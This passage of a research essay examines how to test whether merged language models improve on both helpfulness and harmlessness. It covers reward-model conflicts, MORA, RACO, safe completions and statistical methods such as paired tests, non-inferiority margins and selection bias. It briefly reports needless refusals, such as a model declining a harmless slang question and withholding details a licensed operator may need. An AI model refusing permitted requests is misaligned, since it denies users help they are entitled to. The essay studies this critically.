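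The harmlessness-trained models also did better on LLMBar's adversarial tests of helpfulness, by 23 to 51 points. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to deceive. A simpler explanation fits the numbers about as well. These tests are built so that the more helpful-looking reply is wrong, so a model that generally scores such replies lower will beat chance even if it can't tell which reply is better. Reversing the helpfulness-trained models' choices would score 77%, 79%, 77% and 59% on the four sets, in the order of the table, which beats the harmlessness-trained models on three. The 17.8% on AlpacaEval, where the more helpful-looking reply is usually right, also supports this explanation.

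Some evidence also suggests a real conflict inside the reward models. About half of the neurons that mattered most for one objective also mattered most for the other, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. Switching off these shared neurons in the jointly trained models lowered accuracy by 10 points on the safety tests and 4.4 on the helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpfulness-trained and harmlessness-trained models into the jointly trained ones, the two sources tended to shift the safety results in opposite directions but had almost no effect on the helpfulness results.

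### Two explanations of the conflict

Two papers from 2026 give different reasons for the conflict, and each offers a training method to reduce it. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, attribute the conflict to prompts that have only one purpose. They sampled 16, 32 and then 64 replies to each harmful prompt they tested. More than 30% of the replies received the lowest helpfulness score, and sampling more replies did not raise the ceiling.

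The MORA method joins a harmful request to an unrelated useful one, so a good reply must decline the first and answer the second. For each combined prompt, the developer trains the model to prefer its highest-scoring safe reply over its lowest-scoring unsafe one.

The ceiling comes partly from how the researchers measured helpfulness. They instructed the AI judge not to lower a helpfulness score because a reply is illegal or dangerous, and to give 1 out of 5 only to replies with no useful information. A bare refusal of a purely harmful request therefore scores 1, however many replies they sample. If the prompt also includes a useful request, the model can safely help with that part and score high on both objectives.

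In one comparison on Llama 3, the MORA model gave safe replies to 96.5% of harmful prompts and won 79.1% of helpfulness comparisons. It dominated every other method on those two scores, including a merged model that scored 60.4% and 67.3%. However, the classifier Llama Guard 3 both labelled the training replies as safe or unsafe and graded the final ones, so the harmlessness score is not independent of the training.

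The helpfulness result is stronger evidence because the AI judge that compared the final replies was separate from the reward model that ranked the training replies. When the experiment also trained for truthfulness, the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test with no judge, reached 72.5, compared with 67.0 for ordinary DPO. But none of the three benchmarks Huang and colleagues used has prompts designed to reveal needless refusals.

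*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) locates the conflict in the training steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights affects that objective most. When two gradients oppose each other, a step based on their weighted sum can improve one objective at the other's expense. The paper's method, RACO, adjusts each step in favour of the objective that would gain least, and caps the adjustment so that it can't override the priorities the user set.

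If the training losses are smooth enough, RACO provably approaches models that no small change could improve on every loss at once. The proof is local and concerns training losses, so it doesn't show that the model's replies are on the global Pareto front.

Their summarisation data show how a definition can create conflict. In 60% of the examples, the higher-quality summary was the less concise one. But they had defined the more concise summary as the shorter one, so a useless one-word summary would win on conciseness.

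For helpfulness and harmlessness, the RACO paper trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on preference comparisons from the BeaverTails project and scored their replies with two judge models from the same project. RACO's Pareto fronts looked better than those of two rival methods. RACO used no reward model in training, which removes the most direct kind of circularity, but the judges and training labels come from one project and may share errors.

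GPT-5.1, an outside judge told to put harmlessness first, gave more mixed results. RACO's win rate reached 79% in one comparison but fell below 50% in six of the 24, with a low of 43%. All six involved Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the two models for which RACO had been the only method with a consistent balance on the BeaverTails scores. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights RACO was slightly less harmless than its rivals and much more helpful. This is a trade-off, so a developer who cares most about harmlessness might reasonably choose a rival.

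One of the researchers' examples also shows how hard it is to judge which reply is safer. When asked for slang terms for adult films, the RACO model declined to list any and offered vocabulary from film criticism instead. The researchers consider this the best of three replies, but someone else could call it a needless refusal.

### Counting refusals as safety

A test that counts every reply to a harmful prompt as either a full answer or a refusal builds in a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. A full answer scores (1, 0) on the two measures, and a refusal scores (0, 1). A reply that withholds the dangerous details and gives safe general information might deserve (0.6, 1), which dominates the refusal, but a refusal rate would count it as a failure.

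OpenAI has trained its models to write such replies, which it calls safe completions. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training depends too much on guessing the user's intent. Their example is a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same information was requested in slightly more suspicious wording.

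Safe-completion training scores the reply itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both factors between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting safer alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. The models in one pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The models with safe-completion training were safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. They were also substantially more helpful, and their remaining mistakes were less severe. Since changing only the safety training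 could improve both helpfulness and safety, part of the earlier trade-off came from the choice between answering and refusing.

Some of the gain may reflect a new definition of harm, because OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate now counts as safe.

The helpfulness score can also be misleading, because it averages only the replies that the grader marked safe. Suppose two models both answer 80 easy prompts safely and score 3.5 out of 4 for helpfulness. On 20 hard prompts, the first model gives unsafe answers and the second gives safe ones rated 2. The first model's average is 3.5 and the second's is 3.2, although the second did as well or better on every prompt. This effect would tend to penalise the safer model, so it probably doesn't explain OpenAI's result, but it could distort a developer's comparison of merges.

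Even with safe completions, helpfulness and harmlessness can still conflict. GPT-5 declined to specify currents and battery types for the pyrotechnics request, but a licensed display operator may need those details as much as an attacker would.

Comparisons across models also suggest that a model can refuse less without complying with more harmful requests. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found almost no correlation between the two rates across 21 models (r = −0.032). However, the models come from different developers and vary in skill, so this doesn't show what happens when a developer makes one model refuse less. With only 21 models, the true correlation could also be moderately positive or negative.

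Refusals still account for much of what tests record as safety. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports that GPT-5 had a higher rate of non-harmful output than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but that most of the non-harmful output came from refusals. Refusal rates also don't measure the quality of a refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds explanations and constructive alternatives, an improvement that would not change the refusal rate.

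### What independent scores and human ratings would add

The simplest improvement is to score harm and refusal separately. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses one classifier to detect unsafe content and another to detect refusals in the same replies to 2,915 prompts from three benchmarks. Suppose a merge cuts the rate of unsafe content from 20% to 10%. If refusals stay at 60%, the merge has replaced harmful answers with safe ones, but if refusals rise to 70%, it may only be refusing more often.

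A test of needless refusals should also include prompts that a model should refuse. Otherwise, a model that answers everything will get the best score. *RefusalBench* includes 15 such prompts, with an expected refusal rate of at least 95% for a well-aligned model. Reporting results on both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest provides the same check.

A score is independent only if it was not used to train the parents, select their data or choose the merge weight. Preferably, it should also come from different comparisons and instructions, since two reward models trained on the same data can share errors. If a merge dominates its baseline on both the training rewards and independent scores, the gain is unlikely to be limited to the training rewards. If the lead disappears on the independent scores, the developer can claim only higher training rewards.

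People can check the automatic scores by rating replies themselves. They can tell whether a partial answer solved the user's problem, whether the text is readable, and whether a lapse is trivial or dangerous. They could rate only the replies on which the automatic scores disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote each one.

The sample should include replies from both the merge and its baseline, because a judge that overrates only the merge can create a false Pareto improvement. Overrating both by 5 points would not change the difference between their scores.

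People's ratings also depend on the instructions they are given, as they did in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* experiments. On subjects such as biology, most raters would not recognise which detail makes a reply dangerous, so the developer would need specialists to rate those replies.

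## How much of an apparent improvement could be chance or selection?

Even a test that measures the right quality gives a slightly different score on each new set of prompts. Suppose the current assistant replies safely to 450 of 500 harmful prompts (90%), and a merged model replies safely to 460 of another 500 (92%). The merged model may be safer, or its prompts may have been easier.

### The error bar on a gain of two points

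The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a result. For two rates measured on separate sets of independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.92 × 0.08/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The gain is 1.1 times its standard error. If the two models were equally safe, the merge would still lead by at least this much in about 13% of tests. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true difference in 95% of repeated tests, runs from −1.5 to +5.5 points.

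A one-sided 5% test declares an improvement when the gain exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 3.0 points here. If the merge really is 2 points safer, a test of this size would detect it only about 30% of the time. That percentage is the test's power. To raise it to 80%, the developer needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 2,530 prompts per model.

The value 1.645 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. The formula divides by the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

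Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score. Miller also calculates that, under plausible assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power in a two-sided 5% test takes 969 questions, so a new benchmark should have at least 1,000.

### Giving both models the same prompts

The developer can shrink the error without writing more prompts by testing both models on the same 500. Only the prompts on which the two results differ then affect the comparison, and the standard error becomes

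√((share of prompts with different results − gain²) / n).

The table shows three ways the same scores, 450 and 460, could arise. The fourth column gives the chance that equally safe models would produce a lead at least this large. The exact McNemar test calculates this as the chance that fair coin flips, one for each prompt on which the two models' results differ, would favour the merge at least as strongly.

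| Prompts with different results | Safe only from merge / only from assistant | Standard error (points) | Chance if equally safe | Prompts for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 (unrelated results) | 46 / 36 | 1.8 | 16% | 2,530 |
| 50 | 30 / 20 | 1.4 | 10% | 1,540 |
| 30 | 20 / 10 | 1.1 | 4.9% | 920 |

A merge shares most of its weights with its parents, so the first row is probably too pessimistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to succeed on the same questions. Wang's rule of thumb is that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which would be 1.3 points here. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) made 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals and found that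 the number of individual results that changed was roughly five times the net change in score. That ratio would put the merge in the middle row. Both findings come from tests with right and wrong answers, so a developer should measure the share of differing results on safety prompts directly.

These formulas also assume that the prompts are unrelated, which is often false for safety tests because they include several wordings of the same harmful request. AgentHarm, for example, has a public test set of 176 tasks built from 44 harmful behaviours. If a model always treated the four versions of each behaviour alike, the true standard error would be twice the one calculated from 176 separate tasks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Treating each group of related prompts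 as one unit corrects the problem.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. On that estimate, a reported standard error of 1.8 points should be between 3.0 and 4.5 points.

### "No worse" needs a margin

A Pareto improvement also requires the merge to be no less helpful than the assistant. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 400 of 500 ordinary requests and the merge on 398, and their results differ on 50 requests. The gap of 0.4 points is far from statistically significant. But *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant difference is not evidence that two methods are equivalent, because with only 20 prompts, for example, almost no difference would be significant. For the 500 requests, the standard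 error is 1.4 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true loss is 0.4 + 1.645 × 1.4 ≈ 2.7 points.

More prompts alone cannot solve this. If the two models were exactly equally helpful, that limit would still allow some loss 95% of the time, however large the test. The developer therefore has to choose a margin, δ, the largest loss that would not matter, and test

null hypothesis: assistant's score − merge's score ≥ δ

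alternative: assistant's score − merge's score < δ.

The merge is non-inferior if the upper limit on the loss is below the margin δ. In the example, the merge passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. If two models are equally helpful overall but have different results on 10% of prompts, reaching 80% power requires about 690 prompts for a 3-point margin, 1,550 for 2 points and 6,200 for 1 point.

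Drug companies use this test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) requires the margin to be fixed in advance. It rejects a claim of non-inferiority from a trial that failed to show superiority if the company chose the margin after seeing the results. But a trial planned to show non-inferiority on one main outcome can go on to test for superiority without raising the risk of a false claim.

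There is no standard margin. The European Medicines Agency says each margin needs a justification specific to its clinical context. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses 2 points of accuracy and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action would have serious consequences. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-using models, reports a test with a 7-point margin that reviewers suggested after the results were in, and labels it exploratory. A developer who has no agreed margin can follow *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) and report the tightest margin the data support, which is 2.7 points in the helpfulness example.

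A merge can pass this test and still be less helpful. If the interval for its loss in helpfulness ran from 0.5 to 1.5 points, the merge would be non-inferior at a 2-point margin but demonstrably less helpful. Passing the test supports a claim of ε-dominance, the looser relation that tolerates small losses, and the developer should state the margin with that claim.

Scores for a real merge in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) show why small differences need this treatment. They tested shortened versions of several reasoning models, including a weight average based on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The merge scored 75.2% on HarmBench, a test of safe replies to harmful prompts, against 71.5% for the original. It was also 3 points better at recognising unanswerable questions, but 0.1 points worse on a multilingual knowledge test. Taken literally, the 0.1-point drop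 makes the result a trade-off. The 3.7-point safety gain is uncertain too, because with HarmBench's 400 prompts its unpaired standard error is about 3.1 points.

A careless test makes non-inferiority easier to show. If a judge labelled replies at random, every model would score about 50% and none would look worse than another. The FDA therefore asks for evidence that a trial could have detected a real difference. For language models, *A Calibrated Instrument* describes two checks. The developer compares two sets of answers from the same model, expecting no difference, and then checks that the test detects a model known to be worse.

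### Passing on every objective

Testing several objectives does not always require a stricter threshold for each test, though people often assume it does. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published in a journal in 1982) shows when a stricter threshold is unnecessary. In its example, a buyer tests upholstery fabric against standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance, each at the 5% level, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

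Suppose a merge is unacceptable on at least one objective. To be accepted by mistake, it has to pass the test for that objective, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass other tests too cannot raise that chance. This holds even if the results on different objectives are correlated.

The non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the merge has to pass all of them. But a gain on any one objective is enough, which gives the developer several chances to succeed. With two independent objectives tested at 5% each, at least one false gain would appear about 10% of the time. The developer can avoid this by naming the objective that has to improve in advance, or by testing each of the two for a gain at 2.5%.

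Requiring every test to succeed lowers power. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of two independent tests with 80% power each, which both succeed only 64% of the time. Raising each test's power to about 90% restores the joint power to about 80%. For harmlessness in the most favourable row of the table, that requires about 1,280 prompts instead of 920. Five independent tests with 80% power each would all succeed only about a third of the time, which is another drawback of a long list of objectives.

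Relaxing each test would recover power, but it would also raise the worst-case error rate. With two independent tests at the 22% level, a merge that just fails on both objectives would pass both tests only 5% of the time. But a merge that was much safer and just unacceptably less helpful would pass the harmlessness test almost every time, so it would be accepted 22% of the time. This is Berger's worst case, and merges of a helpful and a harmless parent commonly go wrong this way. The FDA does not allow the relaxation. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) constructs tests that gain power without raising the error rate, but they assume normally distributed results with known variances and correlations.

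### The luck of the best merge

So far the developer has tested only one merge. A sweep tests eleven merges and keeps the best, which favours merges that scored well on the test prompts by chance.

Suppose that all eleven merges have a true harmlessness of 90%. Each score on 500 prompts has a standard error of 1.34 points. The highest of eleven independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.59 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will look too good by about

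1.59 × 1.34 ≈ 2.1 points.

A developer who tested eleven merges, none of them safer than the current assistant, would typically find one that scored about 92%. That apparent improvement is as large as the one in the worked example.

The errors of real merges are not independent. They usually face the same prompts, and merges at neighbouring weights give similar replies. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together, which doesn't affect the choice of winner. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias becomes

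2.1 × √(1 − ρ) points.

The bias is about 1.3 points at ρ = 0.64, which is roughly the correlation between two merges whose results differ on 30 of 500 prompts. It is also smaller when one merge is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has less influence on which merge is selected.

Testing the winning merge on fresh prompts removes the selection bias, since its luck on the old prompts has no effect on the new ones. Agarwal and colleagues did this for MOBO-Merge by rescoring its merges on questions the search had not used. Sampling new answers to the old prompts is not enough, because the winner may have been chosen partly for doing well on those prompts. If the developer retests several merges and reports the best one, the bias returns.

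### How certain is an observed front?

Choosing an observed front also involves selection, because it keeps only the models whose scores no other model beat. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports simulations in which a search found reasonable-looking fronts at high noise levels, but measuring the same solutions again did not reproduce them.

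Bootstrapping roughly shows how stable a front is. The researcher draws prompts at random from the test set, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original set, then recalculates every model's scores and the front. Zeng and colleagues did this 10,000 times for Qwen3-8B and five shortened versions of it, with safety on HarmBench and length of reasoning as the two objectives. The models on the original front usually stayed on it, but exactly the same front appeared in only 30.8% of the resamples, probably because some differences in score were very small. One version missed the front because another had shorter reasoning and scored 65.3% to its 65.0%, a difference of one reply in 400.

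A Pareto front is easier to interpret when each model is reported with its probability of being on the front. *ROM* (2026), a paper on cutting short unnecessary reasoning, reports how often each method appears on the front when the prompts are resampled. These probabilities don't correct for selection, because the resamples are drawn from the same prompts on which some models scored well by chance.

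Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, go further and identify a whole front at a confidence level chosen in advance. Their method works on pairwise human judgements:

1. Compare each model with randomly chosen opponents on each objective, and record its win rate.
2. Accept a model as on the front, or reject it as dominated, once the gaps between win rates are large enough to rule out chance.
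3. Collect more comparisons for the models still undecided, and repeat.

The final Pareto front is correct with at least the chosen probability, assuming a standard statistical model of preferences. Shan and colleagues count a model as dominated only if another model is better on every objective, which makes ties easier to handle.

The number of comparisons needed for this guarantee grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it would be very large for merges. With eleven merges, two objectives, 95% confidence and the paper's default settings, resolving a gap of 2 points in win rate would take about 370,000 comparisons per merge on each objective. Neighbouring merges in a fine sweep could differ by even less. A developer will usually have to leave some merges undecided. *Bayesian multi-objective optimization for stochastic simulators* (2022) describes a search method that allows for this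 by sorting candidates into optimal, dominated and unclassified.

### One released model or a method?

A score can vary for several reasons, and testing on more prompts reduces only some of that variation. The table shows which sources of variation matter for a claim about one released merge and which matter for a claim about a merging method.

| Source of variation | How to reduce or measure it | Released merge | Merging method |
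|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Use more prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Sampled answers | Average several answers per prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Judge | Compare its labels with people's | Yes | Yes |
| Training seeds of the parents | Train new parents and merge them | No | Yes |

**Sampled answers.** A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. Pairing makes averaging more useful. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of about 11 points, a paired one 8 points,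 and a paired one with averaged answers 2 to 4 points.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. A model that answers every harmful prompt unsafely 10% of the time might look perfectly safe if the test used only its most likely reply.

**Judges.** Zeng and colleagues' safety judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human labels on 90% of 513 replies. It flagged 175 of the 195 replies that people called unsafe and 30 of the 318 that they called safe. If those error rates applied to both models in the worked example, true safe-reply rates of 90% and 92% would be measured as about 82.5% and 84.1%, so a real gain of 2 points would appear as about 1.6.

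If the judge instead wrongly flagged 9% of the assistant's safe replies but only 7% of the merge's, the merge would appear 1.8 points safer even if both models were 90% safe, and testing more prompts would make the false gain look more certain. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is low enough.

A training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in seed. On one question-answering test, the pairs differed significantly more often than chance would explain, while on another they did so less often. A seed affects the answers to many prompts, so a larger test cannot average out its effect.

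Variation between training runs matters a great deal for a claim that merging beats training on mixed data, but not for deciding whether to deploy one particular merge, whose weights are fixed. If harmlessness varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for both methods, comparing one run of each gives a difference with a standard error of 2.1 points from seed variation alone, even with a million prompts. Five independent runs of each would reduce it to about 0.9.

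For merging, each repetition needs a new pair of parent models and a new sweep over merge weights, since choosing the weight is part of the method. DARE randomly deletes some of the changes made by fine-tuning, so a claim about DARE also has to account for that randomness, which can be tested by repeating the deletion without further training.

### A test plan for one merge

A developer who wants to claim that a merge improves on the current assistant could proceed as follows.

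1. **Write down the claim.** The merge must be more harmless than the assistant and at most 2 points less helpful. The developer also fixes the scores, the judge, the rule for choosing a merge, and the rivals, including one that costs as much to build.
2. **Set the size of the test.** The smallest harmlessness gain worth having is 2 points. If results differ on 6% of harmful prompts and 10% of ordinary requests, 90% power on each objective takes about 1,300 harmful prompts and 2,150 ordinary requests, assuming that the models are equally helpful. Joint power is then about 81%. The gain seen in the sweep is a bad guide to the size needed, because selection inflates it.
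3. **Sweep on validation data.** The developer scores eleven merges on 500 prompts of each kind and applies the rule. A sensible rule is to take the most harmless merge whose helpfulness is within 1 point of the assistant's. The sweep also shows how often results differ, so the developer can revise the size of the test before it starts.
4. **Freeze one candidate.** Its weights, system prompt and temperature stay fixed from here on.
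5. **Check the test.** The assistant should tie with itself on two sets of sampled answers, and the helpful parent should come out clearly less safe.
6. **Test on fresh prompts.** The candidate, the assistant, both parents and the equal-cost rival all answer the same new prompts. People who don't know which model wrote each reply check a sample from every model.
7. **Report every objective.** The developer gives the paired difference and its interval for each comparison, whether or not it supports the claim.

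The table shows what such a report might contain, using invented results. Each difference is the merged model's score minus the other model's, in points. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and the lower end of each is the limit for a one-sided 5% test.

| Compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | +2.0 (+0.9 to +3.1) | −0.5 (−1.6 to +0.6) | Improvement within the margin |
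| Helpful parent | +30.0 (+27.7 to +32.3) | −4.0 (−5.2 to −2.8) | Trade-off |
| Harmless parent | −3.0 (−4.1 to −1.9) | +22.0 (+20.2 to +23.8) | Trade-off |
| Model trained on mixed data | +0.5 (−0.8 to +1.8) | −1.2 (−2.4 to 0.0) | Undecided |

The developer can claim an improvement on the current assistant with a 2-point margin on helpfulness. Because the plan named that comparison in advance, the claim needs no correction for the other three rows. If the developer had planned to announce whichever of the four comparisons succeeded, there would have been four chances of a false claim, and each test would have needed a stricter threshold.

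The last row does not show that merging is as good as training on mixed data. The mixed-data model could be up to 2.4 points more helpful, and the merge could be up to 1.8 points safer. A larger test could show which of these two models is better, but comparing the two methods would require new training runs with both.
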